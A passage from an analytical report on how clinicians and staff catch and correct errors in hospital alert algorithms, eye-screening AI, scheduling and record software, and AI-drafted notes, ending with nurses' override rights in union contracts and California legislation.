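Bailey and colleagues spent three years studying how two hospitals did this. Hospital X had a sophisticated EHR and an experienced in-house improvement team. It connected the algorithm to the EHR, which prompted ward staff to confirm the diagnosis. If they did, further prompts took them through a bundle of tasks, such as testing the patient's urine within 24 hours, stopping certain blood pressure drugs and talking to a kidney or critical care specialist within 12 hours. The improvement team revised this process many times with ward staff, but the hospital employed nobody specifically to deal with the alerts.

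Hospital Y had a weaker computer system and hired two specialist nurses, who checked every alert by hand. When they judged an alert genuine, the nurses told ward staff, started a similar checklist of tasks and monitored the patient's care afterwards.

### Where people had to step in

Bailey and colleagues use the word "interruptions" for the points where the algorithm's limits created work for people. False alerts caused the least trouble. At Hospital X, a staff member looked at the data and answered the prompt. At Hospital Y, the specialist nurses checked the alerts, and more of these were false because the hospital had chosen an algorithm designed not to miss anyone.

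Cases the algorithm missed were harder to deal with, because the EHR sent no prompt and someone had to suspect AKI without one. Hospital X expected its acute assessment unit to test about 200 blood samples a day and find about 40 possible cases. One person might order a test, another take the blood and a third act on the result, so it could easily happen that nobody considered all the information together.

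The hospital responded by using the safety huddle, a meeting each ward held twice a day at shift handover. The improvement team added AKI to the huddle's checklist and sometimes attended to explain the condition. The huddles worked better on some wards than on others, and where they worked badly, staff might discuss AKI but not act on it in time. Wards also struggled to find someone with the time and expertise to lead a discussion that also had to cover sepsis, falls and other risks.

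Sometimes the hospital had no earlier creatinine result for the algorithm to compare with a patient's new one. Staff then had to get a baseline from another health provider, without shared electronic records. This could take a long time, and someone had to judge whether it was worth doing. At Hospital Y, a specialist nurse could advise the ward that AKI was unlikely, help look for the old result, or get an urgent case treated without it. Ward staff at Hospital X had no such person to ask, and nobody in particular was responsible for the decision.

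### Whether the algorithm hid care work

Bailey and colleagues define "algorithmic work" as work that people do mainly to keep an algorithm functioning, and contrast it with care work, which they do for patients. They argue that the way a hospital coordinates algorithmic work can hide care work. Borrowing a term from research on financial trading, they call Hospital X "dismembered". Its alerts always spread through the hospital before anyone had judged them. At Hospital Y, nurses checked the alerts before they reached the wards.

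The design of Hospital X's system supports part of this argument. The EHR recorded the time of each alert, so managers could monitor how quickly staff completed the tasks that followed. But suppose a nurse became worried about a patient who had no alert, tracked down an old blood result and persuaded a doctor to repeat the test. The alert system would have no record of that effort, so anyone who later used the time-stamped prompts to reconstruct the patient's care, for a performance review or a lawsuit, would miss it.

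It is less clear that the algorithm made this work harder to see. A nurse who suspected AKI in 2013 would not have left a time-stamped record either, and Bailey and colleagues do not compare the hospitals before and after the alert was introduced. They also don't count missed cases, follow one from start to finish or measure how long staff spent on them. They describe their scenarios for missing baselines as hypothetical. Staff may have become less watchful once they expected the software to warn them, which would be a real drawback of the alert, but the study does not show that this happened.

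The difference in staffing also weakens the comparison between the hospitals. Hospital Y had two extra nurses, so any advantage may have come from them rather than from putting a person ahead of the EHR. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that Hospital Y's process depended on the nurses' capacity. Two nurses working standard NHS weeks of 37.5 hours can cover 75 of the 168 hours in a week, and the paper does not explain who checked alerts the rest of the time.

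Bailey and colleagues also credit Hospital Y's own algorithm with eliminating missed cases, without explaining how anyone established this. Even a very sensitive rule cannot flag a patient who has had no blood test. Elsewhere they state that both hospitals adopted the national algorithm, so Hospital Y may not have used a different one. In their summary of the findings, they describe the search for missing baselines as "formally invisible" at both hospitals, although the specialist nurses are their main example of how to make such work visible.

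The researchers observed Hospital X for 28 days and Hospital Y for nine. They reconstructed Hospital Y's process mainly from conversations with the two nurses and others involved in the programme, who may have been inclined to think well of it. At Hospital X, only four of the 24 people they interviewed were nurses, though ward nurses probably did much of the work the paper describes as hidden.

At Hospital X, a person still had to confirm each diagnosis and staff on every ward met twice a day, so "dismembered" is too strong a word. Bailey and colleagues say that people had not disappeared from the process. Their worry about inscrutable algorithms also fits this one poorly, since anyone with two creatinine results and the thresholds can repeat the calculation. Their evidence does support the conclusion that Hospital X asked everyone to look out for missed cases, gave nobody the time to do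 it and had no way of knowing whether anyone had.

Their point about alert fatigue is more persuasive. Other researchers had found that kidney alerts irritated some clinicians, who then found ways to bypass them. Bailey and colleagues suggest these clinicians may have been judging whether the information was credible, and were not necessarily tired of alerts. The same could be true of some nurses who cancelled Duke's earlier direct alert.

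### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it every year. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Meeting the target would have required 2.7 million screenings a year, or 13,500 for each specialist.

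Nurses already did the first part of the screening by photographing patients' retinas and looking for signs of disease. They then sent the images to an eye doctor, usually at another site. Most felt able to tell whether an eye was abnormal but could not grade the severity. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) quotes one nurse: "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Nurses emailed the normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and typically got the results one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message and usually got an answer in days, sometimes in hours.

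Google's deep learning system was expected to give a result in less than ten minutes, and its accuracy in earlier tests was above 90%. The company's researchers installed it in 11 clinics and visited regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses using it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). At the same time, a second study measured the system's accuracy in patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. Google was therefore testing the system, partly to find problems before a wider launch.

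Several nurses were frustrated that doctors at their clinics dismissed their assessments, and they thought the system's results could prove them right. "They don't believe us," one said. Others hoped to learn from the system how to read the images better themselves.

### Dark photographs, slow uploads and long trips

The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a commentary on the study, adds that clinics lacked rooms suited to taking good pictures.

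Nurses retook rejected photographs or tried to edit them. A second photograph could solve the problem, but it delayed the nurse and everyone in the queue by a few minutes. Editing was riskier, because brightening a dark image might get it through the quality check without recovering the hidden detail.

When the nurse could not get an acceptable image, the study's original rules required the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard on people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The nurses were especially frustrated when they thought the rejected image showed a healthy eye. They may often have been right, but rejecting poor images was a reasonable precaution, because the nurses' skill at reading images varied and a blurred or dark patch can cover the part of the retina that matters.

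Most patients have both eyes photographed, so rejecting a fifth of images can affect more than a fifth of patients. Suppose the system rejects 40 of the 200 images from 100 patients, and one rejected image is enough for a referral. Between 20 and 40 patients would have to travel, from 20 if the rejected images always come in pairs to 40 if each comes from a different patient.

Slow internet connections, which nurses could not fix, also delayed screening, because the system had to upload each image to Google's servers before it could give a result. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since six in the morning, and said that in the first two hours "we could only screen 10 patients". A slow connection had mattered much less when nurses sent images by email, because patients did not have to wait for an answer. The new system promised an instant result, so patients had to wait during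 their appointment while the image uploaded.

During the study, the researchers stopped sending every patient with an unusable image to a specialist and instead had specialists review the image and the patient's medical records first. This avoided some unnecessary trips, but specialists again had to do some of the reading that the system was supposed to do for them. MIT Technology Review reported that training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases was also under discussion.

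*AI in the "Real World"* argues that asking nurses and patients beforehand could have prevented these oversights. That is probably true, since a day in one of the clinics would have revealed the poor light and the slow connection, and Google could have planned for both. But someone would still have had to pay for a better room and a faster connection.

The system did help when the images and the connection were good enough. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and called her "unstoppable" with the tool. She also said nurses could identify a positive result immediately and confidently, which led to quicker referrals. Beede worked for Google, but she and her colleagues also published the problems, so there is little reason to think they were trying to make the product look good.

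### The programme since the field study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the accuracy results two years later. It covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked the same images. Their false alarm rates were almost identical. Of all patients, 31.5% were referred for suspected eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

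These results are good evidence that, in ordinary clinics, the system could read retinal images about as well as specialists. They are much weaker evidence about whether it saved work. A specialist read every image in the study as a safety measure, so the study did not test what would happen without that check.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), an independent commentary on the trial, described the system's expected benefits, including freeing up image readers and getting more patients to attend their referrals, as "implied but unproven". Yuan and Lee pointed out that the usual image readers in Thailand's screening programme are not retina specialists, so the safety check might be weaker in routine use. The slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions. Learning about eye disease sooner benefits a patient only if a specialist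 is available to treat it.

Google has expanded the programme anyway. In October 2024 it announced that it was licensing the model to three companies in India and Thailand, which aimed to provide six million screenings over ten years at no cost to patients (*How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*). The Thai partner, Perceptra, accounts for about one million of these (Google Thailand, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*). That is about 100,000 a year, less than 4% of the 2.7 million annual screenings that the ministry's target implied in 2020.

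Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings so far across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. This total is the company's own figure and has no breakdown by country. Neither this announcement nor the one from 2024 states what share of images the system now rejects, who reviews the rejected images or how much time nurses spend retaking them. The model and the cameras may well have improved since 2020, so the rejection rate from the field study may no longer apply.

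### What staff could fix, and who paid for the rest

In both countries, staff coped with the failures they could see and correct. Ward staff at Hospital X could dismiss a false alert, and a Thai nurse could retake a dark photograph. Other failures were either invisible to staff or outside their authority to resolve. A doctor at Hospital X could investigate any patient for AKI, but got no signal when the algorithm missed a case. A Thai nurse knew within minutes that the system had rejected an image, but under the original rules could not decide that the patient did not need to travel.

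The two problems therefore need different solutions. Hospital X could have had someone regularly check a sample of patients who had triggered no alert, which would also have shown how often the algorithm missed AKI. The Thai nurses needed better light, a faster connection and a different referral rule, and more vigilance would not have helped them much. The researchers could change only the rule quickly.

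The burden also fell on different people in each deployment. Hospital Y paid two nurses' salaries, so its managers knew at least part of what handling the alerts cost. Hospital X spread the work across its wards, where it took up the time of staff who had other patients to look after, and nobody measured it. Its patients would have suffered from any case that both the algorithm and the staff missed, although Bailey and colleagues do not report that anyone did. In Thailand, nurses lost time to repeated photographs and complaints about delays, while patients spent mornings in the queue and sometimes missed a day's work for a trip that may have been unnecessary. The change to the referral rule shifted part of that burden to eye specialists, whom the country already had too few of.

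## Clerks, schedulers and other staff who correct automated systems

Hospitals and clinics also use software for tasks other than diagnosis, such as booking operating rooms, finding gaps in patient records and writing up consultations. Clerks, secretaries, nurses and doctors correct this software's mistakes, much as nurses did with the sepsis alerts. Few of these mistakes put a patient in danger within hours, so managers have less reason to look for them.

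### What the scheduling clerks knew

Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025), in *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, studied a Canadian hospital that was developing a surgery scheduling tool with a local company to reduce wasted operating room time. The tool would predict how long each operation would take, identify those likely to overrun and apply rules about which patients should go first. The researchers attended 23 project meetings, spent 82 hours shadowing the clerks who drew up the schedules and conducted 56 interviews. They report no live use of the tool, so their evidence is about what the design left out and does not cover effects on patients.

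Surgeons and the project's sponsors told the developers how scheduling worked, but clerks and nurses took no part. One surgeon said of the clerks, "They just fill the slots." The design therefore relied on the priority category the surgeon had chosen, the factors surgeons thought determined an operation's length, and the order of the waiting list. It treated a patient's anxiety, readiness for surgery or disrupted home life as noise.

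The clerks also interpreted surgeons' shorthand, gathered information missing from the request form and looked for signs that a patient was not ready, such as a recent cancellation or a note from the pre-operative team. They knew which surgeons overbooked, which finished early and which insisted on a particular order. When they had to reschedule someone, they considered whether the patient had travelled a long way or arranged childcare.

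The tool's rule for prioritising cancelled patients could miss some of them. The hospital is a major trauma centre, where an emergency can displace a planned operation, so the developers gave priority to patients labelled "Previously Cancelled" (PC). But the system recorded only cancellations made on the day of surgery, so a patient whose operation the hospital had called off the night before, or earlier that week, got no label. One clerk remembered such a patient: "He chartered a plane to come in and got canceled. He didn't get PC." A clerk who knew about the plane could take it into account when rebooking him, but software that relied on the label could not.

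The developers could fix much of this by counting earlier cancellations too, once someone had told them about the problem. The predicted length of an operation is harder to correct. The tool was to learn from past operations, each filed under a code the surgeon had entered. Surgeons sometimes chose a code because it got them the equipment they wanted and had a shorter average time. In an invented example, surgeons file 100 operations under one code. Eighty are the operation the code describes and take 2.5 hours each, and the other 20 are a different operation and take 4 hours each. The average is 2.8 hours, so a tool that predicts the average allows 18 minutes too many for each shorter operation and 72 minutes too few for each longer one.

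If the tool also took account of who was operating, it might learn a surgeon's habits from the actual times, as the clerks had. But even those times were not fully comparable, because some specialties left out preparation or anaesthesia. The tool also could not learn about the chartered plane from these data, because they did not include it.

Bhardwaj and Faraj see the clerks' discretion as a way of keeping the schedule fair, but they do not test whether it did so. Patients who never mention how a cancellation would affect them may suffer just as much from it as those who do, and the consistency the sponsors wanted could protect these quieter patients. The project also exposed a disagreement over who should be scheduled first. Administrators prioritized waiting time, while a nurse manager asked whether someone who had waited almost a year should go ahead of someone with cancer. Until then,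 clerks had settled such conflicts case by case, and the people who disagreed did not have to confront each other.

### A robot that sent reminders

Alastalo and Lehto (2025), in *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, studied a much simpler system, a software robot, in one of Finland's 21 wellbeing services counties, which organise regional public health and social care. A software robot is a program that performs fixed office tasks such as copying data and sending emails. This one used no AI, partly because the county was unsure what data protection law allowed. The researchers observed more than 70 meetings of the county's data team and interviewed 13 people.

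Primary care staff must record certain facts, including the reason for each visit, in a standard form. The state uses these data to allocate funding, but entries were often wrong or missing. A separate checklist program scanned the records every day and listed the errors. Each Sunday, the robot emailed the staff responsible with the number of errors and a request for corrections. Managers hoped this would save work for the data team, which had about ten members, and for the "main users", who were mostly nurses and secretaries who helped colleagues with the record system on top of their own jobs.

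The robot's email could not link to the faulty entry because an outside company had supplied the robot, and under the county's reading of the law it could not handle patients' personal data. Recipients had to look up their errors on the checklist, then open the patient record system and correct them. Many could not find the error or did not know how to fix it, so they asked the data team or the main users, one of whom described the job as being the "robot's robot".

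Sometimes the robot stopped altogether, once for three weeks. It gave no warning when it failed, so the data team's manager had to check on it herself, and one breakdown during her holiday went unnoticed for weeks. Patients' care did not suffer, but staff had to send the reminders themselves and answer colleagues who asked why the emails had stopped.

Even when the robot worked, it did not get the entries corrected. National guidelines did not let the data team correct an entry on a clinician's behalf. Some errors were made by temporary doctors who had since left and lost access to the system. According to one main user, a head doctor said he would not correct his own errors because he did not know how, did not want to learn and had no time. The data team reworded the email, with little effect. The team's manager then wrote a sterner letter on the robot's behalf, with the approval of two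 top managers. Some main users had expected the emails to fail and kept sending out their own monthly lists of errors.

Clinicians finished some entries, often with help from a main user, and nobody finished the rest. By June 2024, the data team's manager was calling the robot a burden and saying that clinicians' supervisors should enforce the corrections. She later acknowledged that the supervisors were too busy, so the main users had to enforce them. The county kept the robot because it had already paid for it, but did not improve it because a new record system was coming.

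Alastalo and Lehto publish neither error counts nor the hours staff spent, so the amount of extra work is unknown. Some main users found the robot useful, and managers valued the attention it drew to record-keeping. But the managers overlooked much of the work it created for others.

### When repair hides the fault

Much of the research on repair, including Jackson's, treats it as a contribution that makes a system work better or change for the better. *The Darker Qualities of Repair* (Ruckenstein, 2025) argues that some repair restores nothing and only burdens the people who do it. Its case is Apotti, a records platform for health and social care in the Helsinki region that went live in November 2018. Apotti is not itself an AI system. It uses software from the EHR company Epic that a regional company adapts for Finland. In March 2023, Ruckenstein's project held four workshops with 25 physicians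 who used Apotti.

Ruckenstein calls the first kind of futile repair "corrective clicks". The Apotti platform broke a patient's history into many short entries, and a doctor looking for a cardiologist's instructions had to open them one by one, including a note that a nurse had changed a nappy. The clicking gave the doctor a picture of one patient but didn't change the platform, so the next patient's record required the same search.

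"Workflow fixes" changed the platform slightly, but the changes did not always last. One physician who supported colleagues with Apotti hid unneeded tabs for them, because the screen showed twenty and their unit used four. The tabs probably had to be hidden separately for each person, and the physician could only hope that an update would not bring them back. Doctors also moved between units and might then need different tabs.

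"Cosmetic repair" refers to official changes that do not fix the underlying problem. Physicians reported faults to Apotti's support staff and sometimes waited more than a year for an answer. One said support often replied "We can't fix this", because the feature belonged to Epic. Another compared the repairs to scraping mould off a wall and painting over it.

The workshops probably overstate how unhappy physicians were in general. The participants had volunteered, and 18 of the 24 whose answers survived had described their attitude to Apotti as negative beforehand. Ruckenstein invited known supporters of the platform, but many who promised to come did not. However, a regional survey in 2021 also found dissatisfaction, with the share of physicians who agreed that information systems helped improve the quality of care falling from 44% before Apotti to less than 10% after it.

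Ruckenstein's argument is a serious challenge to praising staff for making bad software work. If a doctor finds the cardiologist's instructions after ten minutes of clicking, the patient gets the right treatment, the record shows nothing unusual, and managers see a platform that works. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala describe a more deliberate version from Kevin Carillon's study of a public broadcaster, where people kept the recommendation software running by "patching" it and purposely avoided the root cause of its breakdowns. Apotti's doctors patched because they had patients to treat, not to avoid the root cause, but successful patching can hide a fault whatever the motive.

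Physicians criticised Apotti publicly, however, and in October 2020 the company's managing director responded that the benefits might appear only after years of use. Managers knew that doctors were unhappy, even if they did not know how many small fixes doctors made each day. The greater obstacle in this case was that complaints reached people who could not change Epic's software or who expected the problems to pass.

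Patching can also lead to redesign, because people who work around a fault every day know what needs to change. One group of physicians had to enter the same location code of about 15 digits on every death certificate. They asked for Apotti to fill it in automatically, and about two years later it did. Duke's developers, by comparison, acted on their nurses' feedback within two months.

Which of these happens depends largely on whether the fix leaves a record and who receives it. Extra clicks don't produce a complaint, and people who have learned to cope, or whose earlier reports went unanswered, have little reason to write one. A report is more likely to lead to a change when its reader controls the software and has the money to alter it. Duke's team, for example, had built its own application and was running a pilot. The Finnish data team passed on the request for a link to each error and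 had the IT company load the team's reworded email into the robot, but could not change the county's interpretation of the law or get money for a better robot.

Counting completed requests can mislead managers about progress. The death certificate change saved doctors some typing but left the records fragmented. Managers would learn more by asking staff which workarounds they still use.

### Checking notes and messages drafted by AI

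Some AI systems draft text for clinicians to check. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Software can compare the draft with the version the clinician signs, so these corrections, unlike most corrections to automated systems, can be recorded automatically.

At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used ambient listening AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5% contained made-up information. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start taking aspirin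 for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

At the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. The true number could be higher, because physicians checked drafts of their own consultations, often hours later, and would not have noticed an omission if they had forgotten the same thing. They had also volunteered for the pilot and chose which drafts to rate on the days they took part.

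Omissions were also the main problem in the emergency department of St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, where 20 doctors used an AI scribe for 248 patients in mid-2025. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions to the notes. About 83% of the additions concerned information that the software had transcribed but left out of the note.

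Akhlaghi and colleagues estimated that doctors needed 3.1 hours to read the drafts and 6.5 hours to edit them, or a little over two minutes per note. Typing the notes from scratch would have taken 17.4 hours. After counting the time the software took to write the drafts, they estimated a saving of 7.1 hours. But they calculated all these times from average reading and typing speeds rather than timing anyone, and checking a note against one's memory of a patient is slower than ordinary reading. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a review of such tools, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

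The estimate also assumes that doctors would have typed equally long notes themselves, averaging about 218 words. If they would have typed fewer than about 130 words, the scribe saved them nothing. At least one author is affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe.

Measured times are better evidence that AI scribes can save work even after clinicians check the drafts. Rotenstein and colleagues, whose results appear in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, compared 1,809 US clinicians who adopted scribes with non-adopters. Documentation time per eight scheduled hours fell by 16 minutes more for adopters than for non-adopters. The documentation time should include correcting drafts, provided clinicians did this in the electronic health record.

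Replies to patients' messages are a less promising use. Tai-Seale and colleagues, in a study of 10,679 replies summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and wrote longer replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians writing in Dutch used more than a tenth of the suggested text in only 227 of 919 replies, about a quarter.

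Nurses have also checked AI-written drafts. *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* lists the problems they found in drafts for patients with bladder cancer. Of 188 drafts, 39 gave too little advice about when to seek further help, 26 lacked warnings about dangerous symptoms and 15 were too reassuring. A patient who received one of these drafts uncorrected might have stayed at home when they needed treatment.

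Edits like these could help developers improve the software, and managers could use them to check whether staff are still reading the drafts carefully. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians edit heavily and how many they do not edit at all. In their pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) untouched. They were not necessarily careless, because 68% of the drafts they rated had no errors. An untouched note looks the same whether or not the physician read it, so someone would have to compare a sample of these notes with recordings of the consultations to tell the difference.

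## A Nevada nurse who objected to a sepsis protocol

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes having to refuse an instruction from the charge nurse in order to stop a treatment he thought was dangerous. By contrast, a doctor who finds a mistake in an AI-drafted note can correct it without asking anyone.

### The flag, the fluids and the refusal

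Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he was listening to the ambulance report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse told him to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. This was the hospital's protocol and resembled the fluid step in Medicare's sepsis bundle.

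When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. This tube connects a patient to a machine that removes waste and excess water from the blood when the kidneys cannot. Without working kidneys, extra fluid can build up in the lungs and make it hard to breathe. Hart warned that the routine amount of fluid could do this to her.

The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

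This is one nurse's account, reported in Scientific American, which quotes neither the charge nurse nor the physician and dates the episode only to "a few years ago". A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss a specific case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The article does not name the company behind the alert or include a reply from it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) also lists the developer as unknown, but it draws on the magazine's report and so does not independently confirm the story. The alert may not have used machine learning, since some sepsis alerts apply fixed rules.

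The flag may have been right. Hart objected to the fluids, not the diagnosis, and the article does not report whether the woman had sepsis. A perfectly accurate model could have raised the same flag and set off the same protocol. The harm the fluids would have done is also uncertain, because some dialysis patients with sepsis need fluid, given carefully. The physician's choice of dopamine suggests that a second clinician shared Hart's concern. But journalists are more likely to hear about a nurse who was right to refuse than about one whose refusal delayed needed treatment.

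### What Hart needed in order to stop the treatment

Hart could see the catheter. A Duke nurse reading the woman's record from elsewhere in the hospital could have learned that she was on dialysis only if someone had already entered it, and she had just arrived. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack much of the information that clinicians notice, such as how patients walk and answer questions. A nurse working only from the record also lacks that information.

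He also had time to look at the patient before he started the fluids, although the protocol was meant to speed up treatment. Frequent alerts can use up that time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. This is one nurse's estimate, and if it is right, the share of false alerts was still much lower than Duke's in testing. Kaiser responded that it tests its tools rigorously, monitors them continuously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

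Hart needed to know what the software's alert left out, but not how the software worked. A sepsis flag means that a patient may have sepsis, not that the usual treatment is safe for that patient. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, used similar knowledge to question the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses were told it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe pointed out that these measurements change late in this kind of stroke, and that the device could not detect earlier signs such as slurred speech.

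Hart's knowledge would not have helped if he had felt unable to refuse. He had worked at the hospital for years, and a new or temporary nurse might have found it harder to defy the charge nurse. Scientific American does not report that the hospital disciplined him.

Finally, Hart needed a physician. His refusal stopped the fluids, but the woman's blood pressure was still dangerously low, and he could not prescribe dopamine himself. The physician got involved only because they overheard the argument. If every physician had been busy, Hart would have had to leave the patient to find one or send someone else, and the charge nurse could meanwhile have asked another nurse to start the fluids.

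The Duke nurses were in almost the opposite position, because they were not with the patient and the physicians they deferred to were. If Hart had deferred to the charge nurse, he would have given a treatment that he had judged dangerous after examining the patient himself. He could also stop a treatment by not starting the drip, which a Duke nurse could not do by staying silent on the phone.

### The dispute over Epic's sepsis model

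Scientific American also discusses Epic's sepsis model but does not connect it to Hart's case. Hospitals across the United States adopted the model, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic's marketing suggested. Epic replied that studies in clinical settings had found that the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performed better.

These claims can both be true, because a model that raises many false alarms can still improve outcomes if staff pick out the right patients and treat them sooner. The magazine's account of Epic's reply does not identify the studies, so it is unclear whether they separated the model's effect from the staff's.

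The validation of Epic's updated model at four health systems, discussed earlier, gives some support to the claim about the second version, but it also found that the model still produced many false alarms for staff to handle.

### What nurses' unions claim and what their contracts provide

National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, does not reject AI outright. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes the union's main complaints as false alarms, missed problems and biases that will worsen care for underserved patients. In the union's statement *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of its California affiliate, claims that nurses catch errors "every day" before they reach the bedside, but the statement does not include a count of these errors.

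The union has also surveyed its members. According to Mills Rodrigo, "significant portions" of them disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and summaries for the next shift. Without percentages, the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, we cannot tell how common such disagreement is. Members who distrust the software may also have been more likely to answer, and nurses who disagreed with an assessment were not necessarily right.

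The evidence from UC Davis is stronger because the union representative and the hospital agree on part of it. Beebe used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with managers before the BioButton arrived. The hospital still tried the device, for about a year by her account, and then decided not to adopt it. UC Davis told Scientific American that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe went further and said nurses had noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

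In New York City, about 15,000 nurses went on strike in January 2026 over staffing, pay, benefits and other issues. In *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026), the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) announced the first AI safeguards in its contracts at 12 private hospitals, which cover more than 20,000 nurses, but did not include the wording of the safeguards. Marcelo and Peltz (2026), in *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*, also attribute the AI terms to the union, and the hospital statement they quote does not mention AI.

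The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which criticised the deal from the left, reports that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use clinical judgment, but that the agreement does not stop hospitals from using AI to eliminate nurses' jobs. If this is accurate, the clause would support a nurse in Hart's position who rejected the software's recommendation. It might be less clear what happens once a charge nurse has turned the recommendation into an instruction.

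In July 2026, NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) claimed that Montefiore, one of the hospital systems involved in the strike, planned to lay off nurses who review insurance denials and replace them with AI-powered software.

Other unions have negotiated AI terms. At Munson, a hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, the union's president, Laura Nilsson, told a town hall in March 2026 that nurses did not want technology to "replace nursing judgment", according to Interlochen Public Radio (2026). The union and the hospital reached a contract in June that includes what the Michigan Nurses Association calls "guardrails on AI and technology". Munson's chief nursing officer also welcomed the "guardrails and education for new technology". In November, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported AI protections in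 a contract at Allegheny General Hospital.

"Guardrails" can include a clause that lets nurses override an alert during a shift, or one that requires consultation before the hospital buys the software. Interlochen Public Radio reports that nurses at one New York hospital won a stronger form of consultation in 2025, the right to review AI tools before deployment. Such a right could have let someone ask what the sepsis protocol should do for dialysis patients before one arrived.

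Hart's hospital belongs to Dignity Health, whose nurses in California and Nevada ratified a contract that runs from June 2025 to June 2029. According to the highlights in National Nurses United's *More than 13,500 nurses ratify four-year contract with CommonSpirit/Dignity Health*, the contract keeps all existing patient care and workplace protections, some of which may cover a nurse who refuses an unsafe instruction. The highlights do not mention AI.

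### The right to override in law

In 2026, California's legislature passed two bills that the California Nurses Association had sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, on 30 September and vetoed the other, AB 2575.

California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to preserve licensed professionals' ability to use independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It covers systems that produce predictions or recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, which would include a sepsis alert that used AI. It also bars hospitals from using AI alone to perform clinical work that requires a licence.

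KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported in early September that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because they thought its definition of AI was too broad. After the bill was signed, the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, citing the Mercury News, described the hospital association and the state's main physicians' association as neutral. The physicians had dropped their opposition after the bill's author narrowed it. It is unclear how much the law will change, because neither the author's office nor the nurses' union gave the newspaper an example of a current practice the law would ban.

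AB 2575 dealt more directly with what could happen to a nurse who refused. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it would have banned retaliation against workers for using their professional judgment to decide whether to rely on an AI system. Workers could have complained to the state labor commissioner.

The bill also covered the opposite case, in which a clinician follows a bad recommendation and the patient is harmed. It would have barred developers and hospitals from arguing that the clinician's failure to override the software was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves them of legal responsibility. Under such a law, if Hart had given the fluids and the woman had been harmed, the software's developer could not have used this defence in a lawsuit brought by the woman's family.

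A coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans opposed AB 2575, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software and would expose hospitals to liability if they corrected a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. The coalition also said that professionals already have full oversight of care.

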